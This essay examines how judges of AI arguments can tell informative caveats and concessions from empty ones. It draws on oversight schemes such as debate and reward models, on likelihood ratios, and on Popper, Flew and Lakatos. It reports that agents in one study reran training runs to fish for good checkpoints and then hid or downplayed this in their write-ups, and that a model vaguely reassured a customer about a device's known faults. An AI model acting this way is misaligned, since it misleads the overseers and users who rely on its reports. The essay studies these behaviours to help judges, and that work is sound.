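# Telling real concessions and caveats from empty ones when judging an AI's arguments

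## What makes a concession or caveat empty, and why does it matter to someone judging an AI?

When a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, explains a diagnosis or recommends one method over another in a research report, it usually adds some qualifications, such as that the result may not hold everywhere or that the other side has a point. Some qualifications give readers a reason to trust the argument less, or to trust it only within certain limits, while empty ones only make the argument look more honest. Empty qualifications matter most to readers who cannot check the argument for themselves.

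A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens a claim or the speaker's commitment to it, such as "may" or "in some cases". A *caveat* states a limit of a claim or a risk that comes with it, often using a hedge. A *concession* is an admission that counts against the speaker's position. A pharmacist who recommends a drug but adds that it "may cause drowsiness" is giving a caveat that contains a hedge, "may". If the pharmacist also admits that a rival drug works faster, that is a concession.

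### Judges who cannot check

In research on overseeing AI, a *judge* is the person or model that decides which argument or answer is right. In the simplest case, it is a person, such as a customer, a doctor or an employee of the company training the model. People are slow and expensive, so developers pass much of the work to other models. Some have another language model mark answers against a written scoring guide. Others train a *reward model*, which learns from human preferences to predict how people would rate an output, and then use its scores to train another model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests using such a predictor when there are too few human hours to judge everything. A reward model's scores affect much more than the outputs it rates, because the model trained on them learns to produce whatever scores highly.

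The judge often knows less than the AI being judged. Irving and colleagues pointed out that an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a human to notice. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) start from a user who receives an argument they could not have produced, and note that reading it does not settle whether to accept it. Asking the model to explain itself helps only partly, because an explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer.

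Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took up this problem in philosophy, asking how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. The layperson cannot assess most of the technical premises or how strongly they support the conclusion, but can infer from the way an expert argues that this expert probably knows more, and so that the expert's conclusion is probably right. Rebutting every point when the other expert rebuts none is a fair but inconclusive sign of greater knowledge. Quickness and smoothness are much weaker signs, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can have both without the knowledge. Goldman credits the legal scholar Scott Brewer with the warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it.

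Naming the limits of a claim can make a speaker look as if they have searched for them, but the judge sees only the caveat, not whether any search took place. Caveats can also earn a higher score. The scoring guide for an automated judge in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reserves its top honesty score for an answer that "proactively surfaces limitations and uncertainty when relevant". But a judge who cannot check an answer is poorly placed to know which of its limitations are relevant.

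Researchers use two standard procedures to study this problem. In one, *consultancy*, a single AI argues for an answer and takes questions from a judge who may know less than it does. Experimenters often assign the AI the wrong answer half the time. Zhang and colleagues observe that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, which adds an opponent. Two AI systems state their answers, then take turns making short statements and compete for the judge's verdict, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The researchers hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The rules determine whether an opponent can also hold a debater to its concessions.

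### Two versions of one report

Suppose an AI research agent, a model that plans and runs experiments with little human help, compares two training methods and reports that method B beats method A by 4 points on a standard test. In one version of the report, the agent adds, "Results may vary and further work is needed." In the other, it adds, "The gain disappears when A gets the same tuning budget."

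Training methods have settings, called hyperparameters, such as how far each update moves the model. Researchers tune a method by trying many values and keeping the best, so a method that gets more tries has an advantage unrelated to its merits. The tuning caveat doesn't change the measured 4-point difference, but it removes the reason for preferring B.

The example is invented, but situations like it are common. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) re-examined alternatives to AdamW, the usual algorithm for adjusting a language model during training. Earlier papers had reported that these alternatives made training 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Many of those papers had compared them with a poorly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, tuning AdamW's learning rate alone made training up to twice as fast for a small model. No alternative was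 more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and for models of 1.2 billion parameters the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times.

AI agents can neglect tuning as well. According to *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026), an agent called AIDE tunes too little, and explicit guidance to tune improved its results in seven of nine machine-learning competitions.

Still, tuning does not explain every gain. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested an agent on the same computing budget under two conditions, one in which it could change anything and one in which it could only tune. On a benchmark called Mars-Bench, the unrestricted agent switched to a different underlying model and gained 46.4, while the tuning-only agent gained 4.3. So the tuning caveat could well be false of a particular report, and anyone with enough computing power could check by tuning A properly and rerunning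 the comparison.

### Three ways to be empty

A caveat or concession can be content-empty, uninformative or inconsequential. These three categories are this report's own and don't come from a standard taxonomy.

A statement is **content-empty** if it rules out nothing that bears on the question. "Results may vary and further work is needed" is true whether B is the better method, the 4 points came from tuning, or the scoring script had a bug. No experiment on A and B could prove it wrong, which makes it unfalsifiable, in philosophers' terms.

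In real cases, emptiness of content is usually a matter of degree, and it depends on the question. In an exchange from *Machine Bullshit* (2025), researchers have a Google model play an assistant introducing a home automation device with known connectivity problems. The customer asks for reassurance that the problems aren't serious. The model praises the device and admits to "some connectivity challenges in certain environments". This rules out a flawless product, but the customer asked how serious the problems were, and almost any rate of dropped connections would fit the reply.

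People who try to define empty caveats also disagree about what counts as one. The scoring guide in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) tells a judging model to credit hedging but not "empty filler with no real limit on certainty", and it lists "it depends" as an example of genuine hedging. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) gives "It depends on how one defines causation" as an example of performed hesitancy, which looks reflective but states no condition. Both can be right, since a speaker may or may not go on to say what the answer depends on.

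A statement is **uninformative** if the speaker would make it equally often whether the main claim was right or wrong. Even a precise statement can be uninformative. Suppose the agent gets into the habit of ending every comparison with the tuning caveat, whether or not it has tested for the effect. The caveat is as precise as before, and in some reports it will be plainly false, but its presence no longer helps the judge tell a sound comparison from an unsound one.

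Medical disclaimers carry the same risk. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) defines a disclaimer as any explicit statement that the model has no medical licence and that its answer is no substitute for professional advice. Such a statement is clear and true. If a model attached it to every medical answer, it would have some value as a reason to see a doctor, but it wouldn't help patients tell the model's correct answers from its mistakes.

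A concession is **inconsequential** when it should have weakened the speaker's conclusion and confidence but left both unchanged. For example, the agent writes that B's gain disappears when A gets the same tuning budget, then says two lines later that B is clearly the better method and should replace A.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each (GPUs are the chips that train AI models) and asked each for a new training technique. When progress stalled, both reran near-identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up still presented an improvement, and mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures.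 Sol's write-up left them out. Fable 5's readers therefore learned only part of the decisive fact, and the conclusion they were given did not take it into account.

An admission should weaken a claim only if it bears on that claim. An agent that admits B needs slightly more memory has no reason to weaken a claim about accuracy, and a judge who demanded a weaker claim after every admission would only teach the agent to admit less.

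A concession or caveat can have one of the three faults without the others. A bare "I am unsure" has almost no content about A and B, but if the agent writes it only when it is often wrong, it is among the most useful things a judge could read. The tuning caveat has plenty of content, but it gives the judge no information because the agent appends it to everything. An inconsequential concession can be both exact and informative. An attentive judge can use it to draw the conclusion that the agent avoided, but a judge who reads only the last paragraph will be misled.

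### Putting a number on information

Probability theory gives a measure of how much a judge can learn from the fact that a speaker made a statement. It is the *likelihood ratio*:

P(statement | claim wrong) / P(statement | claim right)

The numerator is the probability that the speaker makes the statement when the main claim is wrong, and the denominator is the probability that the speaker makes it when the claim is right. If the ratio is 1, the statement gives no information about whether the claim is right. The further the ratio is above 1, the more the statement should lower the judge's trust in the claim.

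Suppose an agent has written 100 reports, and the main claim is wrong in 20 of them. It wrote "I am unsure" in some of the reports, as follows.

| | "I am unsure" | No such statement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Claim right | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The agent wrote "I am unsure" in 12 of 20 wrong reports (60%) and in 8 of 80 right ones (10%), so the likelihood ratio is 60/10 = 6. A judge who knew only the agent's general record would put the chance of error in a new report at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. On reading "I am unsure", the judge multiplies the odds by 6 and gets 6 to 4, a 60% chance of error. This agrees with the table, where 12 of the 20 reports with those words were wrong. If the words are absent, the chance of error falls to 10%, because only 8 of the 80 reports without them were wrong.

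Now suppose the same agent wrote "Results may vary and further work is needed" in 18 of the 20 wrong reports and 72 of the 80 right ones. Both rates are 90%, so their ratio is 1. Of the 90 reports with that sentence, 18 were wrong, so the judge's estimate that a report is wrong stays at 20%. The tuning caveat would be just as uninformative if the agent used it equally often in wrong and right reports.

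Goldman used the same kind of ratio to work out how much a second expert's agreement adds to the first's opinion. If the second expert is as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when the first is right, the agreement adds no evidence, whether it comes 40%, 80% or 100% of the time. Likewise, an agent that adds caveats to 40% of its reports, regardless of which are sound, gives the judge no more information than one that adds them to every report.

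A ratio can also fall below 1. An agent that checks its work carefully may be right more often and also more willing to list exact limits. In that case, a detailed caveat is a reason to trust the main claim more.

Whether a caveat matters also depends on which claim the judge has in mind. The tuning caveat, if true, undermines the claim that B is the better method but doesn't affect the claim that B scored 4 points higher in this test.

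A caveat's likelihood ratio depends on the speaker's habits, so a judge with only one report cannot tell how often the agent attaches "I am unsure" to correct claims. The judge needs either a record of earlier reports whose outcomes are known or some way to test the particular caveat.

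## When does a caveat say anything that could be wrong?

A judge who has only one report can still ask whether a caveat says anything that could be wrong. Philosophers of science faced a similar problem when they tried to separate theories that an observation could refute from theories that fit any observation. The best-known answer is Karl Popper's, and parts of it apply better to caveats than to the theories he wrote about.

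### What a claim forbids

Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, compared laws of nature to prohibitions. The law of conservation of energy, for example, amounts to "There is no perpetual motion machine." A report that such a machine is running in a particular place would contradict the law. Popper called simple reports of this kind *basic statements*, and he called the ones that a theory forbids its *potential falsifiers*. A theory's *empirical content* is the set of its potential falsifiers. By this definition, the more a claim forbids, the more information it gives about the world. "It will rain tomorrow or it won't" forbids nothing, so it gives no information.

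A claim has more content than another if it rules out everything the other rules out and something else too. Popper's example starts from "All orbits of heavenly bodies are circles." Changing "heavenly bodies" to "planets" makes the claim less universal. Changing "circles" to "ellipses" makes it less precise, because a circle is only one kind of ellipse. With both changes, it becomes "All orbits of planets are ellipses", which is much harder to refute.

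The weaker claim is also more likely to be true. It follows from the stronger one, so it is true whenever the stronger one is, and it may be true even when the stronger one is false. Popper concluded that a claim's probability falls as its content increases.

As a small example of how hedging uses this trade, suppose an agent compares methods A and B on ten benchmarks (standard tests), with no ties. B can win or lose on each, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of results. For simplicity, assume that all patterns are equally likely.

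| Claim | Patterns allowed | Patterns forbidden | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B wins on all ten | 1 | 1,023 | 0.1% |
| B wins on at least eight | 56 | 968 | 5.5% |
| B wins on at least six | 386 | 638 | 37.7% |
| B wins on at least one | 1,023 | 1 | 99.9% |
| B may win on some | 1,024 | 0 | 100% |

Each hedge makes the claim safer by allowing more results. The final claim is completely safe because it would still be true if B lost on all ten. The exact percentages depend on treating the patterns as equally likely, and Popper warned that any such numbering is partly arbitrary, but the order of the claims does not depend on that assumption.

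A qualification that names an exact exception doesn't make a claim less specific, though. "B wins on nine benchmarks and loses on translation" allows exactly one pattern of results, as does "B wins on all ten". If the agent leaves translation out and claims only the other nine, the claim allows two patterns. By contrast, "B wins, though perhaps not everywhere" could fit almost any pattern.

Error margins are another useful kind of hedge. Popper mentions a measurement of the electron's charge as (4.774 ± 0.005) × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units. The margin weakens the claim, but other laboratories can tell from it which results would conflict with the claim.

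### The invisible gardener

The philosopher Antony Flew argued that a speaker can qualify a claim until nothing is left of it, using a parable in *Theology & Falsification* (Flew, Hare and Mitchell, 1971). Two explorers find a jungle clearing where flowers and weeds grow. One believes a gardener tends it, and the other disagrees. They keep watch but see nobody, so the believer suggests the gardener is invisible. They put up an electrified fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but the wire never moves and the dogs never bark. The believer now says the gardener is also intangible, silent and scentless. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

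Flew called this "the death by a thousand qualifications". He argued that to assert something is to deny its opposite, so a speaker who would let nothing count against a claim has not asserted anything. He was criticizing religious language, such as the claim that God loves us as a father loves his children. When a child dies of cancer, the speaker adds that God's love is "not a merely human love", and Flew asks what the assurance is now worth.

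The benchmarks give a way to check his conclusion. Suppose the agent starts with "B wins on all ten" and withdraws the claim for one benchmark at a time. Each withdrawal doubles the number of patterns the claim allows. After three withdrawals it still rules out 1,016 of the 1,024 patterns, and after nine it still rules out half of them. Only the tenth leaves it empty. Qualifications can therefore destroy a claim, but a heavily qualified claim may still have plenty of content. Flew accepted this. He noted that H. G. Wells's Invisible Man could not be seen but was otherwise like any other man. Flew worried that people do not always stop in time, and may give up the whole assertion without noticing.

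The other two contributors challenged Flew. R. M. Hare described a lunatic who is convinced that all Oxford dons want to murder him and who takes every friendly don as proof of their cunning. By Flew's test, the lunatic asserts nothing. Yet the dons have good reason to be nervous, so Hare concluded that an attitude no evidence could shake may still matter a great deal. Some caveats also matter without being assertions. "See a doctor" is advice, so it cannot be false, but following it may help a patient. Flew's test suits only caveats that the speaker offers as information.

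Basil Mitchell's reply, which is more useful to a judge, was that evidence can count against a belief without being decisive. He imagined a member of a wartime resistance who meets a stranger, trusts him completely, and later sees him in police uniform handing over patriots. The partisan still believes the stranger is on his side, but admits that what he saw counts against that belief. If he calmly dismissed everything he saw, his belief would become an empty formula. A judge can therefore ask what would make a speaker less confident, as well as what would make the speaker give up the claim.

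### What would prove "this may fail" wrong?

Many caveats contain "may", which makes them hard to judge by Popper's test. Popper pointed out that a single white raven would prove "There are white ravens" true, but no observation can contradict it, because nobody can search the whole world for all time. He therefore classed such statements, taken on their own, as non-empirical.

"This method may fail" has the same weakness. It can mean that the method fails in at least one case somewhere, or that its probability of failure is above zero. A single failure would confirm the caveat, but no number of successes could refute it, because they can't establish that the probability is exactly zero. An agent can therefore add "this may fail" to every report without any risk of being proved wrong.

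Statements of probability are a problem even when they contain a number. For example, "this coin lands heads half the time" does not strictly rule out any finite series of tosses. Popper noted that if particles moved at random for long enough, they would almost certainly obey the law of gravity for some period by chance, so randomness could "explain" any regularity. He therefore proposed a methodological rule that scientists should never explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents.

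With such a rule, a caveat that gives a rate becomes testable in practice. Suppose the agent writes that its method fails in at least 1 run in 100, on average, and that the runs are independent. If the caveat is true, the chance of 1,000 runs without a failure is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The caveat could still be true after 1,000 clean runs, but a sensible judge would reject it. The same runs are no evidence against a bare "may fail" unless the judge supplies a rate.

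A time limit can also make a caveat refutable. In Popper's example, no run of heads can refute the claim that every head will be followed by a tail sooner or later, because the tail could still come. But two heads in a row refute the claim that the very next toss after a head will be a tail. Likewise, 100 successful runs would refute "this will fail within the next 100 runs" but not "this will fail eventually".

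Sometimes a speaker can make a caveat checkable just by saying where to look. Chemists searched in vain for element 72, hafnium, until Niels Bohr used his theory to predict several of its properties. Popper used this case to show that an existence claim can add content when it is joined to other statements. Likewise, "There are datasets on which B fails" becomes checkable when the speaker specifies which ones, as in "B fails on datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples."

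### Testing claims in groups

Even a precise caveat can survive a test that seems to refute it. *Five Duhemian Theses* (1975) opens with two statements by the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who held that a physicist can never test one hypothesis alone, only a whole group. When a prediction fails, at least one hypothesis in the group is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The philosopher W. V. Quine went further and argued that people could revise any of their beliefs in response, even the laws of logic. Writers often combine the two ideas as the Duhem-Quine thesis, but Pigliucci's *The Demarcation Problem* separates them because Duhem had in mind only adjustments within the theory's own field. Duhem's version alone makes it hard to show that a caveat is wrong.

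The earlier caveat was that B's gain disappears when A gets the same tuning budget. If B still won by 4 points after A got that budget, the result would refute the caveat only if the search for A's settings covered sensible values and the scoring script worked. The agent could blame either, and it might be right. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and looked for another cause, which led them to Neptune.

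According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper accepted that in practice one conflicting observation is never enough to refute a theory. He answered that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". For the tuning caveat, the agent could state how many settings A must try and over what range. Without such details, a judge cannot easily tell a fair objection to the test from a change made only to rescue the claim.

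### Laudan's objection and the replies to it

Popper hoped that falsifiability would separate science from everything else. Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, argued that no proposed criterion, including Popper's, does this. In his view, a satisfactory criterion must state conditions that every science meets and nothing else does. Popper's criterion counts astrology and flat-Earth theory as science, as long as their proponents name some observation that would change their minds. It also leaves unclear whether "There are atoms" is scientific, however good the evidence for atoms.

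*Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem* (Bárdos and Tuboly, 2025) gives further examples on both sides. In the 1930s, Wilhelm Reich promoted a box that supposedly collected a healing energy called orgone. His theory is nonsense, but it is testable because it predicts that people who sit in the box will get better. String theory, a leading approach in fundamental physics, has hardly any contact with experiment. Laudan's view became widespread. Bárdos and Tuboly cite a 1997 survey of 176 philosophers of science in which 89% thought science has no universal criterion.

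Laudan's most important point for a judge is that a claim can be testable without deserving belief. An agent could invent the caveat "B fails on datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples" without running any experiments, and the caveat would easily pass Popper's test. The test can show that a caveat has content, but not that it is true or that the speaker had any reason to make it.

Laudan also objected that Popper's way of comparing content works only when one claim follows from the other. It can't rank relativity against astrology, for example, because neither implies the other. This objection matters less here because a hedged claim normally does follow from the unhedged one, as "B wins on at least eight" follows from "B wins on all ten". The method can therefore measure how much a speaker has weakened a claim, though it still can't compare a caveat about tuning with one about errors in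 the test data.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* describes several replies to Laudan and a revival of the field. Pigliucci argues that Laudan asked for too much, since people use the word "game" without difficulty even though no single feature is common to all games. He proposes rating fields by degree, according to how much evidence they have and how coherent their theories are. For comparing rival theories, he points to Bayesian methods, which use probability to work out how far evidence should change a belief.

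In *Demarcating, defining, and diagnosing pseudoscience* (2025), Sven Ove Hansson agrees that borderline cases do not make a distinction useless. He also separates defining a term from applying it. Most people know what a bacterial disease is, but it can take a specialist to decide whether a patient has one. Popper wanted to settle cases from the logical form of statements, but Hansson thinks this leaves out the subject knowledge usually needed to decide.

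The caveat "Results may depend on the learning rate" looks like a specific limitation to a layperson, but a machine-learning researcher knows that it applies to almost every method.

### How much could the evidence change?

A graded test fits these replies better than a strict yes or no. The judge asks how strongly some possible evidence would favour the caveat over a rival claim, or the rival over the caveat. Suppose the caveat is that a method fails in 1 run in 100, and a critic thinks that it fails in 10 in 100. If 50 independent runs all succeed, the comparison is

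P(50 successes | 1% failure rate) / P(50 successes | 10% failure rate) = 0.99⁵⁰ / 0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 117

The 50 successful runs favour the caveat over the critic's figure by about 117 to 1. A few failures would have favoured the critic's figure instead. "The method may fail" can't be compared in this way, because it fits both rates and gives no probability for 50 successes. A claim such as "failures are rare" is vaguer than a stated rate, but it can still be tested to some extent. If half the runs failed, that would count against it, although nobody can say exactly how much.

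The judge should also ask what the caveat adds to what they already knew. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance that B's lead came entirely from tuning will raise that to nearly 100% if they trust the agent's tuning caveat. A reader who was already sure that results may vary learns nothing from "Results may vary." A customer who had never heard that scores change from one training run to the next might learn from it that they do, but not by how much.

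The judge here assumes the statement is true and asks what follows, unlike with the likelihood ratio in the previous section. The tuning caveat can therefore do well on this test even if the agent adds it to every report.

### Doubt about the world and doubt in the speaker

"The gain may disappear on larger models" can mean two things. It can mean that some larger models show no gain, which experiments on larger models could test. It can also mean only that the speaker doesn't know whether the gain will last, and no result from those experiments would show that the speaker wasn't in doubt.

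When an agent puts a number on its doubt, the judge can test that number across many claims, but not from a single case. If the agent is 70% sure that the gain will last, and it disappears, the agent can fairly reply that it allowed a 30% chance of that. But of 100 claims that the agent marked as 70% sure, about 70 should turn out to be right. If only 40 do, the agent was far too confident, unless the claims all depended on the same mistake. A later section covers how to score stated probabilities.

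Popper's test applies to one statement at a time, so it misses the value that "I am unsure" can have over many reports. It also misses that the statement is false if the speaker was sure. Researchers can look for signs of this in a language model by asking it the same question repeatedly and measuring how much its answers vary.

### Honest hedges that fail the test

Requiring a caveat to say something that could be wrong exposes many caveats that make an argument look careful but commit the speaker to nothing, such as "There may be exceptions" when the speaker names none. The same requirement exposes a main claim that has been qualified too far. If an agent defends B as "better for the right use case", and the right use case turns out to be any case where B is better, no result could count against the claim.

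A strict judge would also reject some hedges that an honest speaker ought to make. One example is "I have not tested B on languages other than English, and it may fail there." Nothing could refute "it may fail there", but the admission that the agent has not run the test is useful, and a judge can check it against the agent's records.

Caveats about rare failures are harder to judge. After 1,000 independent runs without a failure, an agent is still right to warn that the method may fail. It can make the warning more precise by adding that, with 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 0.3%, since a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. Before any runs, the agent has no basis for a figure, so a judge who rejected a bare "may" would be asking it to make one up.

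In some subjects a direct test may never be possible. Bárdos and Tuboly describe how palaeontologists infer dinosaurs' colours from scraps of fossilised skin and feathers. When palaeontologists write that an animal "may have been" a certain colour, they are reporting the state of the evidence, and a firmer statement would be less honest.

A caveat can be true by logic alone and still help someone. No observation could contradict "A correlation does not prove a cause", but a reader who was about to treat a correlation as proof has a reason not to.

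## When is a qualification only a rescue of the original claim?

When a qualification appears only after someone objects, the judge can compare the claim before and after the objection. Philosophers call a change to a claim *ad hoc* (Latin for "for this") if its only purpose is to save the claim.

Suppose someone says that all bread is nourishing, and then people in one region of France fall ill from eating the local bread. The speaker replies, "All bread is nourishing, except bread from that region." The new claim is clear and may be true, but the speaker has given no reason for the exception. If the speaker instead excludes bread made from grain infected with a certain fungus, anyone can look for the fungus in the region's grain and check whether infected grain from elsewhere also makes people ill.

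The regional exception is ad hoc only as a replacement for the earlier claim. A reader who didn't know its history would see nothing wrong with it, and a chemist who had long known that the region's soil was poisoned could have written the same sentence before anyone fell ill.

### Popper's rule and two problems with it

Defenders of a theory can always escape a conflicting result by adding an assumption, redefining a term or doubting the experimenter. Logic alone cannot prevent this, so Popper proposed a rule of conduct that scientists should accept an added hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more testable, so that the system rules out more possible results than before. They should then treat the amended system as new and test it again. He made an exception for harmless additions, such as the suggestion that a single unrepeatable measurement was a mistake.

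The bread example doesn't fit this rule well. If the speaker means that bread from the region is harmful, the new claim rules out about as much as the old one. For this reason, Schindler (2018), in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, doubts that such an exception makes the claim less testable, but the exception is still a poor repair.

A speaker can also satisfy the rule by adding a testable but unrelated statement. Votsis (2016), in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, imagines someone who explains lightning by saying that Zeus throws thunderbolts when he is angry, and then adds that falling objects near the Earth accelerate at about 9.81 metres per second squared. The combined claim is testable and passes the test, but the explanation of lightning is no better. Votsis calls two parts of a claim disjointed if they have no true consequence in common, neither affects the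 other's probability, and together they imply nothing new. A new commitment therefore counts in a claim's favour only if it is connected to the part that was challenged.

### Judging a series of changes

When a prediction fails, scientists usually keep their central ideas, which Imre Lakatos called the *hard core*, and adjust the assumptions around them. He called the resulting series of theories a *research programme*. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968), he proposed judging the series, rather than a single theory, by what each change adds.

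A series of theories is *theoretically progressive* if each new theory has more testable content than the last, and so predicts something new. It is *empirically progressive* if some of those predictions come true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), a research programme must meet both conditions to count as progressive, and otherwise it is *degenerating*. Lakatos thought Marxism was degenerating because its supporters explained each failed prediction only after the event.

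Lakatos had earlier studied the same problem in mathematics. Leonhard Euler conjectured that in any polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A defender of the conjecture can exclude solids with hollows, then those with tunnels, and so on. This could end with the claim that the formula holds for every solid for which it holds. An exclusion can also be too broad, because the formula works for some solids with tunnels.

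Lakatos let scientists state a claim with unexplained exceptions, as long as they went on treating the exceptions as problems to solve. They could say that all bodies obey Newton "except for seventeen anomalous ones", which he thought Popper would never allow a good scientist to say. By Lakatos's standard, an agent may honestly report that B loses on two benchmarks for unknown reasons, but it would be wrong to treat the matter as closed.

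In 1973 the philosopher Elie Zahar distinguished three senses of "ad hoc", which Votsis quotes. A theory is

- **ad hoc₁** if it has no novel consequences compared with its predecessor;
- **ad hoc₂** if none of its novel predictions has been verified;
- **ad hoc₃** if it comes from its predecessor through a change to the surrounding assumptions that does not fit the spirit of the programme's heuristic, meaning its general guidance on how to solve problems.

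For Zahar, a consequence of a theory is novel if the scientists who built the theory were not trying to explain that consequence. Votsis objects that if two scientists arrived at the same theory, but only one of them was trying to explain a certain fact, the theory would be ad hoc only for that scientist.

### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier separately proposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off its predicted orbit and calculated where the planet should be. In 1846, observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of Le Verrier's position.

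The proposal of an unseen planet saved Newton's theory, but it also passed Popper's test, because astronomers could check it by pointing a telescope at the predicted position. It wasn't ad hoc₁, because a new planet would have effects beyond the orbit of Uranus. It wasn't ad hoc₃ either, because Newtonians normally dealt with a disturbed orbit by looking for another body. It was ad hoc₂ until observers found the planet.

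In 1859 Le Verrier tried the same solution for Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). Le Verrier suggested that one or more unseen bodies were orbiting inside Mercury's path. Astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan and searched for it for decades without finding it. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the extra shift with a new theory of gravity that didn't require another planet.

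Proposing Vulcan was as reasonable as proposing Neptune, but Vulcan did not exist. Of Zahar's labels, only ad hoc₂ applied to the proposal, and it continued to apply because none of the proposal's new predictions was ever confirmed. If its defenders had responded to every failed search by claiming that the planet was a little fainter, without predicting anything new, those changes would have been ad hoc₁ even though the original proposal was not.

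### The contraction hypothesis

Physicists in the nineteenth century believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along two arms at right angles, and reflected them back. If the Earth moves through the ether at speed v, light moves through it at speed c, and each arm has length L, the times for the round trips should be

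along the motion: (2L/c) / (1 − v²/c²)

across the motion: (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²)

The first time is slightly longer, so turning the apparatus should have shifted the pattern the two beams made when they met. Michelson and Morley found no shift of the expected size.

Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald separately suggested that objects shrink along their direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). This would shorten the arm along the motion by exactly enough to make the two times equal. Popper used their suggestion as his example of a bad rescue because he thought it had no testable consequences beyond the result it explained.

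In 1959 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that Popper was wrong. The contraction makes the travel time independent of an arm's direction, but the time still depends on v. If the arms have different lengths L₁ and L₂, the two times differ by

2(L₁ − L₂) / (c√(1 − v²/c²))

This difference should change as the Earth's speed through the ether changes over the day and the year. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike built an apparatus with unequal arms, and in 1932 they reported no such change. The contraction hypothesis, taken alone, had therefore led to a false prediction. Popper admitted his mistake but maintained that the hypothesis was less testable than Einstein's special relativity.

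Einstein had called the contraction hypothesis ad hoc in 1915, long before Kennedy and Thorndike's result, so he must have had another reason to dislike it. The hypothesis was flawed because Lorentz justified it by assuming that the forces holding matter together change with motion just as electrical forces do, and he himself admitted that there was "no reason" to assume this.

### Leplin and Schindler on what makes a rescue ad hoc

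In 1975 Jarrett Leplin proposed five conditions, some with several parts, that a hypothesis must meet to be ad hoc. It must remove a conflict between a theory and an experimental result. It must have no support except that result. There must not yet be sufficient grounds to call it true or false. It must be consistent with accepted theory. The theory it rescues must also have other problems that seem connected to this one and suggest a deeper fault. The early contraction hypothesis fits these conditions well, since other experiments had also failed to detect the ether, and Lorentz conceded that inventing a special hypothesis for each result was "somewhat artificial".

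Schindler offers a simpler account based on coherence. A hypothesis introduced to save a theory from some evidence is ad hoc if that evidence supports the hypothesis but neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it. Such a reason might be a derivation or a causal explanation, and the theory that supplies it must have its own evidence.

The two accounts agree that the proposal of Neptune was never ad hoc, even before anyone saw the planet, because Newton's theory gave astronomers a good reason to expect another planet. Leplin noted that astronomers at the time showed no sign of thinking otherwise. Philosophers who define "ad hoc" as a lack of independent evidence have to say that the proposal was ad hoc until Neptune was discovered. By Leplin's and Schindler's standards, the proposal of Vulcan was not ad hoc either, since it had the same theoretical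 backing.

Under Leplin's account, the contraction hypothesis was no longer ad hoc after the Kennedy-Thorndike result, because physicists then had grounds to call it false, but under Schindler's it still was, because the result did not supply the missing reason. Schindler also objects that, under Leplin's last condition, no rescue of a theory with only one problem could be ad hoc.

A hypothesis that passes a test may still be ad hoc, depending on the criterion used. Physicists had complained that they had to set many values by hand in the Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles get their mass. The discovery of the Higgs particle in 2012 confirmed a prediction, but the values were as arbitrary as before. Schindler therefore thinks the mechanism is still ad hoc, although it would not be ad hoc under a criterion that requires only independent evidence.

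Schindler's account is closer to what a judge needs when an AI changes its claim, but it is easier to abuse. Lorentz devised his argument about molecular forces after he thought of the contraction. Zahar accepted that argument as a derivation and concluded that the contraction hypothesis was not ad hoc. Schindler replies that the argument only made the contraction plausible, and that it relied on an electrical balance that cannot exist. A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any exception within seconds, so a judge must check that the reason is good.

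### Some rescues are right

In beta decay, a type of radioactivity, an atomic nucleus emits an electron. By the late 1920s, physicists knew that these electrons carried varying amounts of energy, usually less than the nucleus had lost. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up the conservation of energy to explain the difference. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle carried away the rest. He called the idea a desperate remedy, and nobody knew how to detect the particle. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it, by then called the neutrino, in 1956.

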